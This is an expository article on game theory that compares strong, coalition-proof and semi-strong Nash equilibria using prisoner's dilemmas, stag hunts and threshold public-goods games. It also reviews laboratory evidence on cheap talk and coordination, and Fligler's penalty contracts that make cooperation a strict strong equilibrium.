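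The rule does not hold in larger games because it leaves out every coalition that has more than one player but not all of them. With $n$ players there are $2^n - n - 2$ such coalitions, which is 3 for three players and 1,012 for ten. Fligler uses the three-player game to show that a Nash equilibrium can be unique and have the highest total payoff without being strong.

Dominance does not protect the equilibrium against pairs either, because it compares a player's two choices while everyone else's choices stay fixed. When player 2 defects, player 1 gets 10 by cooperating and 9 by defecting, so cooperating is better, as dominance requires. But both payoffs are higher than the 8 that player 1 gets when nobody defects, because player 2's defection raises player 1's payoff.

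The game lacks positive externalities, the condition that one player's defection never raises another's payoff. If the condition held, the payoff of 10 could be at most 8, and the payoff of 9 would have to be lower still. The same comparison applies to each defector in a group of any size, so dominance would then be enough to make full cooperation a strong equilibrium.

### Would the pair hold together?

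The main objection to strong Nash equilibrium is that the pair's agreement would break down. If player 3 cooperates, players 1 and 2 face the following game.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | (8, 8) | (10, 1) |
| Player 1 defects | (1, 10) | (9, 9) |

To exploit player 3, the pair must solve a two-player prisoner's dilemma with the labels reversed. Both do better if they both defect as agreed than if neither does, but each gains by going back to cooperation and leaving the other with 1. If both go back, each gets 8 again.

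Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, argue that strong equilibrium is too strong because it requires an agreement to resist even deviations that are themselves unstable. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, had proposed coalition-proof equilibrium for settings where players can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. A joint deviation in such a setting is also a non-binding agreement, so it should have to pass the same kind of test as the agreement it replaces.

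Their definition is recursive: it starts with one player and builds up. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) restates it in the following form.

1. In a game with one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if it maximises that player's payoff.
2. In a game with $n$ players, a profile $s$ is self-enforcing if, for every coalition $S$ smaller than $N$, the joint choice $s_S$ is coalition-proof in the game that the members of $S$ play among themselves while everyone else keeps to $s_{-S}$.
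3. A profile is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing profile gives every player strictly more.

*Coalitional Rationalizability* (Ambrus 2006) gives a simpler form of the second step for three players. A profile is self-enforcing if it is a Nash equilibrium and no pair can move to strategies that both prefer and that form a Nash equilibrium of the game between the two of them.

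Full cooperation passes this test in Fligler's game. Each pair would like to move to (9, 9), but the only Nash equilibrium of the pair's own game is (8, 8). A self-enforcing profile must be a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, and full cooperation is the only one, so it is also the only coalition-proof equilibrium.

The same reasoning makes universal defection coalition-proof in the prisoner's dilemma. In the four-player public goods game, all four players would gain by contributing together, but each could then gain further by keeping the token. The agreement to contribute is therefore not self-enforcing, and neither is any agreement among three players. Universal defection is the only coalition-proof equilibrium.

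Moreno and Wooders's result on repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies, mentioned earlier, covers both games. They prove it by showing that no self-enforcing deviation by two or more players can use a deleted strategy, because the player assigned that strategy would gain by switching to another. In both games, every profitable joint deviation has at least one member who would gain by abandoning it alone.

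Coalition-proofness therefore selects the only Nash equilibrium in both games, whether that equilibrium is the best outcome or a poor one. Shinohara (2020), in *Coalitional equilibria in non-cooperative games with strategic substitutes*, reports a similar result for a broad class of games that includes the private provision of public goods. In these games, a player's best contribution never rises when others contribute more, and larger contributions by others either always help the player or always hurt them. The coalition-proof equilibria in pure strategies are then exactly the Nash equilibria, even if there are several.

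### Games with no coalition-proof equilibrium

An equilibrium may not exist even under a weaker test. Liu and colleagues describe a variant of an example by Bernheim and colleagues in which three players divide five coins. Each player votes for a ranking of the three players. If at least two votes agree, the player ranked first gets 3 coins, the second gets 2 and the last gets nothing. If all three votes differ, nobody gets anything.

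In any Nash equilibrium where the players cast definite votes, at least one player gets nothing. Both of the others must have ranked that player last, since otherwise the player could gain by copying one of their votes. At least one of the other two gets 2 coins or fewer. That player and the player with nothing can agree on a ranking that gives them 3 and 2 respectively. The one with 3 cannot do better. The one with 2 could gain only by copying the third player's vote, but that vote ranks them last. The deviation is therefore self-enforcing, so no such equilibrium is coalition-proof.

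Moreno and Wooders analyse a smaller game of the same kind, in which each player effectively names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they share five coins and the third gets nothing.

| Players who name each other | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If no two players name each other, all three get nothing. Suppose players 1 and 2 have named each other and player 3 has named player 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, but if players 2 and 3 switch to naming each other, player 2's payoff rises from 2 to 3 and player 3's from 0 to 2. Player 3 can then do better by pairing with player 1, who can do better still by pairing with player 2, which restores the original pair. Moreno and Wooders show that this game has no coalition-proof equilibrium even if a mediator can coordinate the players' choices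 with a lottery.

### Who may break up a deviation

The cycle also illustrates a criticism of the definition. The definition treats the joint deviation by players 2 and 3 as self-enforcing, even though player 1 can immediately tempt player 3 away. This is because only members of the deviating coalition may deviate further, which excludes player 1.

Xue's (1999) *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium* gives a three-player game in which this restriction matters. The players start from an equilibrium with payoffs (2, 2, 1). Players 1 and 2 can move together to (3, 3, 0), and neither would then want to move again, so the starting point is not coalition-proof. But player 3 would then change strategy, which leads to (1, 4, 1). Player 1 would get less than at the start, and so would refuse to join if they foresaw this. Xue's alternative lets any coalition object to any proposal, and the players judge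 each objection by the agreement it finally leads to.

Ambrus raises a different problem with a game in which each of three players has three strategies. The only coalition-proof equilibrium is the profile in which all of them use their third. Every player would do better if all three used only their first two strategies, in any combination. The equilibrium is coalition-proof only because none of those combinations is self-enforcing, so a move to any of them does not count as a valid deviation. Ambrus concludes that coalition-proofness is reliable only if coalition-proof equilibria also exist in every smaller version of the game.

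### When the stronger test is appropriate

The objection to strong equilibrium assumes that a coalition's members cannot make binding agreements. If they can, the pair in Fligler's game can sustain its deviation. Suppose players 1 and 2 sign an enforceable contract under which anyone who returns to cooperation pays the other an amount $p$. If the partner defects as agreed, cooperating gives a player $10 - p$ and defecting gives 9, so defecting is better when $p$ is above 1. If the partner cooperates, defecting gives $1 + p$, and cooperating gives 8 because the two payments cancel. With $p$ above 7, defecting is therefore dominant for both players, and player 3 gets 1.

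Fligler assumes that players can sign such side contracts before the game and so tests for strong equilibrium with transferable utility. The assumption is natural when the game itself comes from a contract, since players who can enforce one agreement can probably enforce another. Payments inside a coalition usually need some enforcement too, because a player could otherwise break a promise to share the gains from a deviation. The transferable-utility versions therefore fit best where agreements bind. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, start from binding agreements and study which coalitions form and how efficient the outcomes are.

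The stronger test also suits a game designer who does not know whether the players will be able to enforce agreements. Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, as *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) notes, so a cooperative outcome that passes the strong test is safe whether or not coalitions can make binding agreements. In Fligler's game, full cooperation is safe only if coalitions cannot make such agreements.

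### Limiting which groups can deviate

Another response to the objection is to apply Aumann's strong test to fewer coalitions, as Braggion and colleagues do by limiting coalition size. A profile is called $k$-strong if it passes the test for all coalitions of at most $k$ players, so a 1-strong profile is a Nash equilibrium. In the earlier 100-player public goods game, only groups of 63 or more gain by contributing, so universal defection is 62-strong.

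A large $k$ therefore does not indicate a good outcome. Full cooperation in Fligler's game is only 1-strong, although it has the highest total payoff and the coalition of all three players cannot improve on it.

Which players can communicate may matter more than the size of a group. Shinohara works with a list of permitted coalitions because geography, law or politics may keep some players from communicating. In Fligler's game, any permitted pair can upset full cooperation. For example, players 1 and 2 can do so even if neither can reach player 3. Full cooperation survives if the list contains only the single players and the group of three, which would fit players who can make agreements only when everyone takes part.

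That protection is hard to guarantee in practice. *On Perfectly Coalition-proof Nash Equilibria* argues that real players can almost always communicate, directly or indirectly, and that nothing can stop groups from coordinating.

Shinohara also limits which deviations a feasible coalition may choose. A semi-strong equilibrium only has to withstand deviations that are Nash equilibria among the deviators. A near-strong equilibrium only has to withstand deviations from which no member would gain by switching back to the old strategy. The pair's joint defection meets neither condition because either member gains 1 by switching back, so full cooperation in Fligler's game is both semi-strong and near-strong.

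### Agreements that use a shared lottery

Players who can talk can also agree to let a shared lottery choose their actions. Moreno and Wooders argue that both agreements and deviations should be allowed to use such lotteries, and show why with a three-player version of matching pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win 1 each and player 3 loses 2. Otherwise players 1 and 2 lose 1 each and player 3 wins 2.

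This game has no coalition-proof equilibrium without a shared lottery. In two of its three Nash equilibria, players 1 and 2 choose the same side and player 3 chooses the other, so players 1 and 2 gain by switching sides together. In the third, all three toss separate fair coins, and players 1 and 2 expect to lose half a penny each. If they both choose heads for certain, they match player 3 half the time and expect to break even, and neither can then gain by switching alone.

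If players 1 and 2 can share a lottery, they can let one fair coin decide whether both choose heads or both choose tails, while player 3 tosses a separate coin. Each player's expected payoff is 0. Players 1 and 2 cannot do better against player 3's coin, and player 3 cannot do better against theirs. Player 3 also has no reason to join either of them, because anything that helps one side hurts the other. No coalition can gain by deviating, so the agreement is strong as well as coalition-proof.

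Shared lotteries can also remove equilibria, because coalitions can use them to deviate. In an example from Moreno and Wooders, two firms decide whether to enter a market with room for only one. If one firm enters alone, it gets 1 and the other loses 1. If both enter, each loses 2, and if neither enters, each gets 0. When each firm enters with probability one half, each expects to lose 0.5. This is a coalition-proof equilibrium if the firms must randomise separately, but both would prefer to toss one coin to decide which of them enters, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.

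The result also depends on when the players can plan a deviation. In the two-player game of Chicken, both players get 6 if both give way and 0 if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. A lottery that instructs the players, with probability one third on each outcome in which at least one gives way, gives both 5 on average. Moreno and Wooders reject this lottery because the players can raise their average to 5.25 by agreeing beforehand to increase the probability of mutual giving way to one half. They compare their definition with that of Einy and Peleg, who let players deviate only after learning their instructions. A player told not to give way then expects 7, the highest payoff in the game, and would refuse to change the agreement.

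A shared lottery cannot produce a strong equilibrium in Fligler's three-player game, for the same reason as in the prisoner's dilemma. Players would follow the lottery only if it always assigned them their dominant choice, which here is cooperation, and each pair still gains by defecting together.

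## The stag hunt and public goods with a threshold

In a stag hunt, no player or group gains by abandoning full cooperation, whereas some player or pair does in the prisoner's dilemma and in Fligler's three-player game. Each player does best by cooperating if everyone else cooperates, so the only reason not to cooperate is fear that someone else won't. Crawford's (1991) *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* traces the example to Rousseau's 1755 discussion of the origins of the social contract.

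Each of $n$ players hunts either stag or hare. Hunting hare always gives a payoff of 1. Hunting stag gives a payoff of 3 if all $n$ players hunt stag, and 0 otherwise.

### Three Nash equilibria, one of them strong

All-stag is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to hare gets 1 instead of 3. All-hare is also a Nash equilibrium because a player who hunts stag alone gets 0 instead of 1. In any other combination of pure strategies, someone hunts stag, gets 0, and would gain by switching to hare.

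The game also has one equilibrium in which players randomise. A player is indifferent between stag and hare when the chance that all the others hunt stag is exactly 1/3. If everyone hunts stag with the same probability $p$, this requires $p^{n-1} = 1/3$, or

$$p = 3^{-1/(n-1)}.$$

This probability is 0.33 for two players, 0.69 for four and 0.89 for ten. There is no other mixed equilibrium. If one player hunted hare for certain, nobody else would hunt stag. If a player hunted stag for certain while others randomised, the chance that all the others hunted stag would be below 1/3, so that player would prefer hare. Each player's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium is 1, the same as when everyone hunts hare.

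All-stag is a strict TU strong equilibrium. Suppose $d$ members of a coalition of $k$ players switch to hare. The coalition's remaining stag hunters get nothing, so its total falls from $3k$ to $d$, a loss of at least $2k$ because $d \le k$. All-stag is also the only strong equilibrium, because its total is $3n$ and no other profile has a total above $n$. Even Aumann's version excludes the other two Nash equilibria, since every player expects 1 in them and would get 3 if all moved to stag together.

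Only the coalition of all players can gain by switching from all-hare to stag. If 99 of 100 players switch, all 99 get 0, so all-hare is 99-strong. It is not coalition-proof, however, because all-stag gives everyone more and no smaller group would abandon it. Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium therefore both select all-stag here.

### When three contributors out of four are enough

Now suppose four players each decide whether to pay 1 towards a public good. If at least three pay, the group gets the good, which is worth 2 to each player, whether or not they paid.

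| Others who pay | Payoff from paying | Payoff from not paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |

A player gains by paying only when exactly two others pay. The pure-strategy Nash equilibria are therefore the profile in which nobody pays and the four profiles in which exactly three players pay. It is not an equilibrium for all four to pay, because any one of them could stop paying without losing the good.

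The four profiles with exactly three contributors are TU strong. Suppose a coalition of $k$ players deviates from one of them. If fewer than three players then contribute, each member loses a benefit of 2 and saves at most 1, so the coalition loses at least $k$. If three or more still contribute, everyone keeps the benefit and the coalition's total contribution is no lower than before, so it gains nothing. No other profile is TU strong, because all four players could deviate together to one of these profiles and raise their total payoff to 5, from 4 when everyone contributes or 0 when nobody does, for example.

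None of the four equilibria is strict. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 pay and player 4 does not. Players 3 and 4 can swap roles, which changes their payoffs from 1 and 2 to 2 and 1 but leaves their total at 3. Cooperation is stable here but not unique. The number of such equilibria grows quickly with group size. If six of ten players must pay, there are 210.

The multiplicity depends on the players being interchangeable. If player 4's cost of contributing is 1.1 instead of 1, the profile in which the other three contribute becomes the only TU strong equilibrium, and it is strict. In any other profile with three contributors, player 4 could pay the idle player between 1 and 1.1 to take over, and both would gain. Without such payments the idle player would refuse, so all four profiles remain strong in Aumann's sense.

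Each player's benefit must also exceed the cost of contributing. If the good were worth only 0.9 to each player, three contributors would still raise the group's total by 0.6, but each would lose 0.1 and prefer to withdraw, so the game would have no TU strong equilibrium.

### Raising the threshold to four

If all four players must pay, full contribution is again the only strict TU strong equilibrium. It gives each player 1, for a total of 4, while every other profile has a total of 0 or less, so the four players together would gain by switching to full contribution. The equilibrium is strict because a coalition of $k$ players that withdraws any contribution loses $2k$ in benefits and saves at most $k$.

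The game is now a stag hunt. The profile in which nobody pays is still a Nash equilibrium, and a single refusal makes the other three contributions worthless. A player should pay only if the chance that all three others will pay is above one half. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to pay, each must pay with a probability above about 79%. The higher threshold also lowers the group's best total payoff from 5 to 4, because a fourth player must now pay. Players can create such a threshold by making pledges that take effect only if everyone pledges.

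### Would a promise to hunt stag mean anything?

Strong equilibrium rules out all-hare on the grounds that the players would agree to switch to stag together. Aumann's later paper *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) questioned whether such an agreement would have any force. His example was a two-player stag hunt in which hare gives a slightly higher payoff when the other player hunts stag.

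| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | (9, 9) | (0, 8) |
| Player 1 hunts hare | (8, 0) | (7, 7) |

A player who intends to hunt hare gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if not. Each player therefore wants the other to hunt stag, whatever they plan to do themselves, and will promise to hunt stag either way. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that the agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

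Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of a promise. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma has neither property. A promise to hunt stag in Aumann's game is self-committing but not self-signalling, and the dispute is over whether the first property is enough to make it credible.

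Aumann's argument does not apply to a stag hunt in which hunting hare always yields 1, because a hare hunter gains nothing by misleading the others. It also does not apply when all four players must pay for the public good, since a player who refuses gets 0 whatever the others do. It does apply when three payments are enough, because a player who plans not to pay gets 2 if the other three pay and 0 otherwise.

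Joseph Farrell had already discussed the criticism in 1988, and found it compelling if players choose their move before their message but much less clear if they choose the message first. A player who has not yet chosen a move may expect the promise to be believed, in which case keeping it is the best move. Charness points out that both positions are internally consistent, because the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to believe. In support of Aumann, it is always an equilibrium for players to ignore messages, so talk by itself removes none of the original equilibria. John Harsanyi wrote in 1995 that Aumann's arguments had persuaded him to stop selecting equilibria for their higher payoffs and to rely only on which equilibrium is less risky.

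In some theoretical models, talk helps. Charness describes one by Hurkens in which sending a message lowers the sender's payoff, however slightly, and the only player who can send messages always gets their preferred outcome. A mild dislike of lying could lower the payoff in the same way.

When players talk before the three-of-four game, they must also settle who contributes nothing. Each would like to be that player, and if two announce that they will not contribute, the group falls short. Farrell and Rabin analyse this kind of conflict in a two-player game where both want to coordinate but each prefers a different way to do it. They conclude that bargaining can use up much of the gain from coordinating, and they cite an experiment in a similar game in which messages from both players worked much less well than messages from one.

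### What groups do without messages

The best-known evidence on larger groups comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In their minimum-effort game, each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and receives, in dollars,

$$0.60 + 0.20 \times (\text{lowest effort in the group}) - 0.10 \times (\text{own effort}).$$

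Everyone earns 1.30 if all choose 7 and 0.70 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns 0.10. The game is a stag hunt with seven effort levels instead of two. It is a Nash equilibrium for all players to choose the same effort, whatever the level, but only the equilibrium at 7 is strong. It is also strict, because if any group lowers its effort, the minimum falls and every member earns less than 1.30.

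The subjects played in groups of 14 to 16, could not communicate, and learned only the lowest effort chosen in their group after each round. Crawford reports that first choices varied widely and that 72% of subjects reached the lowest level within ten rounds. The experimenters then made effort free, and 96% chose the highest level by the fifth round, so the subjects evidently understood the payoffs. When effort became costly again, 84% fell to the lowest level within five rounds.

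In fixed pairs, 90% of subjects reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but when subjects changed partners every round, their choices drifted without a clear trend. Fixed pairs therefore differ from the large groups both because each subject has only one person to worry about and because lasting partners can influence each other's later choices.

Group size matters even without that influence. Suppose stag pays 3 and a player thinks each of the others will independently hunt stag with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them do is 0.9 with one other player, 0.73 with three and 0.23 with fourteen. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if this chance is above 1/3, so with the same belief about each of the others, the player does better hunting stag in a group of four and hare in a group of fifteen.

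### Messages between two players

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested messages in a two-player game where hare always pays 800 and joint stag pays 1,000 each. Aumann's argument does not apply to this game. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared it with a version where the argument does apply, in which hare pays 900 if the other player hunts stag and 700 if not. Their 160 subjects met a new opponent in each of ten rounds, and in half of the sessions both players announced a choice before making it. Charness used payoffs in the proportions of Aumann's example and two less risky variants, and let only one player send a written message. The table gives the share of pairs in which both hunted stag.

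| Experiment | Does Aumann's argument apply? | No messages | One player sends | Both players send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, last 11 of 22 rounds | No | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, hare always pays 800 | No | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, hare pays 700 or 900 | Yes | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Charness, three payoff versions | Yes | 16% | 86% | – |

Clark and colleagues' results support Aumann. Subjects announced stag about equally often in both games, but they were much more likely to keep their word in the game with a safe payoff of 800. When both players had announced stag, both hunted it 137 times out of 148 in that game and only 32 times out of 130 in the other. Players in the other game were also right to doubt the announcements, because even after both had announced stag, the chance that an opponent would hunt it was about one half, too low to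 make stag the better choice.

The two games differ in risk as well as in the incentive to mislead. Hunting stag is worthwhile if the other player does so with probability above 0.8 in the safe-payoff game and above 0.875 in the other. Risk alone probably does not explain the gap in behaviour, since Charness varied the required probability from two thirds to seven eighths and found no significant difference.

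Charness's own results point the other way. The 252 subjects, at a university in Barcelona, played ten rounds with changing partners, and senders who promised to hunt stag did so 94% of the time. Habit does not explain this, because in a prisoner's dilemma with the same written messages, 79% of senders promised to cooperate and only about 10% of them kept the promise. Charness also tried Clark and colleagues' less favourable payoffs with one-way messages, and both players hunted stag in 84% of pairs. The Manchester experiment still differed in that both players sent messages, they sent them by computer, and the subjects came from elsewhere. Charness does not claim to know which of these differences matters.

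The results also supported Farrell's point about timing. When senders had to choose their action before writing their message, joint stag fell from 86% to 38%. Of the six groups in this treatment, two almost always hunted stag, two soon settled on hare, and two were still mixed at the end. Under the most conservative statistical test, these groups did not differ significantly from those without messages. Receivers could not see the sender's action with either order, so the order should make no difference to players who care only about their payoffs.

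Honest messages do not guarantee the better equilibrium. In a third game, Clark and colleagues set the payoffs so that a hare hunter preferred the other player to hunt hare too, which removed any reason to lie. Subjects mostly kept their agreements, but they announced stag only 48.5% of the time, and play settled on hare. Joint hare paid 900 and joint stag paid 1,000, and the experimenters suspected that the extra 100 was not worth the risk.

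### Messages in larger groups

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, let groups of nine exchange messages in van Huyck and colleagues' minimum-effort game. Before each of eight rounds, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 and saw how many players had sent each number. Six of the eight groups with messages ended with a majority choosing the highest effort, compared with none of the four groups without messages. In a related game where pay depended on the group's median effort, so that one cautious player could do little harm, the counts were seven of eight with messages and two of eight without.

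Average earnings are a stricter standard than whether a majority chose the highest effort, because a single low choice cuts everybody's pay. The four groups without messages earned between $4.23 and $4.90 per person, out of a possible $10.40. Five of the eight groups with messages earned more than $7.50, including one that earned the full amount, but another earned only $3.90, less than any group without messages.

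In the minimum-effort game, about 80% of subjects chose the highest effort in the first round, with or without messages. But in three of the four groups without messages, one person started with the lowest effort and the others quickly followed. Messages usually prevented this collapse, although in two groups players began to announce the highest effort but choose a lower one, and efforts fell. A player who plans a middling effort loses nothing if the others choose high effort, so the incentive Aumann described exists here in a weaker form.

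Other researchers have tried to make promises more credible. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, asked players to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth before exchanging messages. Coordination rose by nearly 50 percent, senders told the truth more often, and receivers trusted them more. Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, let players in the minimum-effort game commit to their announcements step by step. In theory, rational players then reach only the efficient outcome. In the laboratory, subjects earned significantly more than without this option, and groups were more efficient than under several forms of non-binding talk.

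## Contracts in which defectors destroy part of their own payoff

A prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, but the players can agree to change the payoffs before they play. Fligler proposes a "losing contract", under which anyone who defects loses part of their payoff and nobody else receives it.

The simplest case has two suspects. If neither confesses, each serves one year in prison, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. A sentence of $x$ years gives a payoff of $11 - x$. Before the interrogations, the suspects sign a contract that adds six years to the sentence of anyone who confesses.

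| | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |
| Only player 1 confesses | (11, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Only player 2 confesses | (1, 11) | (1, 5) |
| Both confess | (6, 6) | (0, 0) |

Silence is now strictly dominant, so mutual silence is the only Nash equilibrium, and nobody serves the extra six years. Mutual silence is also a strict TU strong equilibrium, because the pair's total payoff falls from 20 to 6 if one player confesses and to 0 if both do.

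Without the contract, a player gains 1 by confessing if the other stays silent and 5 if the other confesses. A penalty must exceed 5 to make silence dominant, and Fligler sets it at 6 by adding 1 to the larger gain. A penalty of 3 would turn the game into a stag hunt. Mutual silence would still be a strict strong equilibrium, but mutual confession, now worth 3 each, would also be a Nash equilibrium because a player who switched to silence alone would get 1. Removing this second equilibrium requires the larger penalty for only one player. If player 2 faces a penalty of 6, player 2 stays silent whatever player 1 does, and a penalty of 3 is then enough for player 1, who gets 10 from silence and 8 from confessing.

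### Dominance plus positive externalities

The same method works in any finite game in which the players agree on a cooperative profile. A penalty slightly above the most a player could gain from each defection makes cooperation strictly dominant. Cooperation may still not be a strong equilibrium, as in the three-player game in which pairs defect together, but it is one if the game also has positive externalities.

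Let $s^*$ be the profile in which everyone cooperates, and suppose that two conditions hold for every player $i$ and all choices $s_{-i}$ by the others:

1. Cooperation is strictly dominant: $u_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) > u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ for every $s_i \ne s^*_i$.
2. Externalities are positive, so a cooperator does best when everyone else cooperates: $u_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \le u_i(s^*)$.

Dominance makes full cooperation the only Nash equilibrium. To show that it is also a strict TU strong equilibrium, suppose that a coalition $S$ switches to $t_S$ while all outsiders keep cooperating. Take any member $i$ who has stopped cooperating. That player would gain by returning to cooperation alone, and would then have at most the payoff from full cooperation:

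$$u_i(t_S, s^*_{-S}) < u_i(s^*_i, t_{S \setminus i}, s^*_{-S}) \le u_i(s^*).$$

The first step uses dominance and the second uses positive externalities. Members of $S$ who still cooperate also get at most $u_i(s^*)$, by the second condition. At least one member has defected and lost, and no member has gained, so the coalition's total payoff is strictly lower and side payments cannot make the deviation profitable.

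A losing contract makes the first condition hold without breaking the second, because the penalty depends only on the defector's own choice and changes nobody else's payoff. A fine paid to another player would give that player a reason to welcome the defection.

The proof does not require full cooperation to have the highest total in the original game. Suppose a lone confessor in the suspects' game got 25 instead of 11. A penalty of 16 would leave that player with 9, and mutual silence would be a strict strong equilibrium with a total of 20. But the players could reach a total of 26 by agreeing that one should confess and compensate the other. Efficiency in the original game therefore matters when players decide which contract to sign, while efficiency after signing follows from the two conditions.

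### A penalty of 0.7 in the running example

In the four-player public goods game, a penalty of 0.7 for each token kept turns the 0.6 gain from keeping a token into a loss of 0.1. Externalities are positive because each contributed token adds 0.4 to everyone's payoff. Full contribution is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it is also a strict TU strong equilibrium.

A group of $k$ players that quits together gains $1 - 0.4k$ per token without the contract, as shown earlier, and 0.7 less with it.

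| Size of group | Change in its total per token kept, no contract | With a penalty of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −1.3 |

Single players are the hardest to deter, because a larger group bears more of the harm its defectors cause. In general, the penalty must exceed $1 - m$. If the penalty were exactly 0.6, a lone defector would break even, every profile would be a Nash equilibrium, and full contribution would still be the only TU strong equilibrium, but a weak one.

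The contract doesn't reduce anyone's payoff if everyone contributes, but if all four players keep their tokens, each ends with 0.3 instead of 1.

### More than two levels of cooperation

Fligler's main theorem covers games in which players can cooperate to different degrees. Player $i$'s strategies run from 1, the most cooperative, to $k_i$, the least. Such a game with two players is a prisoner's dilemma if every pair of neighbouring strategies of one player, combined with every pair of neighbouring strategies of the other, forms a classical prisoner's dilemma. With more players, the same must hold for every two players, whatever the others choose.

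This definition implies positive externalities. In a classical dilemma, the lone defector has the highest payoff in the game and the lone cooperator has the lowest, so a player gets more when the other cooperates, whether that player defects or cooperates. Applying this comparison to one pair and one step at a time shows that nobody loses when others become more cooperative.

The penalty for choosing strategy $k$ is

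$$r_{i,k} = \sum_{j=2}^{k} \max_{s_{-i}} \big[u_i(j, s_{-i}) - u_i(j-1, s_{-i})\big] + \varepsilon_{i,k}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon_{i,2} < \varepsilon_{i,3} < \cdots$$

Each term in the sum is the most that the player could gain by moving one step further from cooperation. The small amounts $\varepsilon_{i,k}$ make every step a strict loss. Fligler suggests setting $\varepsilon_{i,k} = k - 1$, on the assumption that one unit is the smallest amount that would change a player's choice. The formula then fixes every penalty, so the players only have to decide whether to sign.

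By Fligler's Theorem 1, this contract makes full cooperation the only Nash equilibrium, and that equilibrium is also a strict TU strong one. The same is true in every restricted game, where a budget limit or a regulation has removed some players' most cooperative strategies, except that those players choose the most cooperative strategy they have left. The proof above still works with the most cooperative strategy still available in place of full cooperation.

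The formula adds up the steps because of restricted games, in which a player may be unable to cooperate fully. Suppose that moving from full to half cooperation gains a player either 1 or 3, depending on the others, and that moving from half to none gains 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the whole move always gains 4. If the penalties only had to outweigh the gain relative to full cooperation, they could be just above 3 for half and just above 4 for none. A player who was unable to cooperate fully would then face a penalty only about 1 larger for choosing none over half, and would sometimes gain 3. The formula sets the penalty for none just above 6, so moving from half to none always adds more than 3 to the penalty.

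### Whether a token must return more than one half

Fligler applies the theorem to the linear public goods game only when $m$ is above 1/2, because the definition requires any two players to gain by cooperating together, and two contributors gain only if $2m > 1$. The running example has $m = 0.4$, so it does not meet this condition. Fligler warns that the analysis might not work for small coalitions in such games.

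The contract does work with the full penalty, since the proof above needs only a positive $m$ and a penalty larger than $1 - m$. The table shows that pairs lose 0.5 for each token they keep. The assumption that $m$ exceeds 1/2 matters for restricted games. Suppose $m$ is 0.4 and players 3 and 4 can no longer contribute. The contract still leads players 1 and 2 to contribute, and each gets 0.8 instead of the 1 they would have had if nobody had contributed. At this $m$, at least three players must contribute to be better off, while two are enough when $m$ is above 1/2.

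Fligler concludes that there is no reason to encourage cooperation in such a restricted game, but considers only the payoffs of the players who still have a choice. Each token that players 1 and 2 contribute is still worth 1.6 to the four players together, and half of this goes to players 3 and 4.

### Reduced penalties and where strictness is lost

A player who might later be unable to cooperate has a reason not to sign. In the running example, if nobody were able to contribute, the contract would leave each player with 0.3 instead of 1. Theorem 2 therefore caps the penalties. Let $b_i$ be the payoff that player $i$ gets when everyone chooses their least cooperative strategy. After the contract, the player receives

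$$u_i^* = \max\big\{u_i - r_{i,k},\ \min\{b_i, u_i\}\big\}.$$

The penalty can reduce a player's payoff to $b_i$ but no lower, and a player whose payoff is already below $b_i$ is not penalized. A second rule protects a player who cooperates more than everyone else by lowering that player's cooperation to the level of the next most cooperative player. When players can only contribute or keep a token, a lone contributor gets the token back.

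Theorem 3 extends the contract to public goods that need a minimum total contribution. If contributions fall short, all players get their contributions back and end with $b_i$. Contributions above the minimum improve the good. By contrast, in the earlier game where three of four players had to pay, players lost their payments if fewer than three paid, and a fourth payment added nothing.

The next table shows the running example under each arrangement, with a penalty of 0.7. Each cell gives the payoff from contributing, then the payoff from keeping.

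| Others who contribute | Full penalty | Reduced penalty | Reduced penalty, minimum of three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4, 0.3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.8, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1.2, 1.1 | 1.2, 1.1 | 1.2, 1 |
| 3 | 1.6, 1.5 | 1.6, 1.5 | 1.6, 1.5 |

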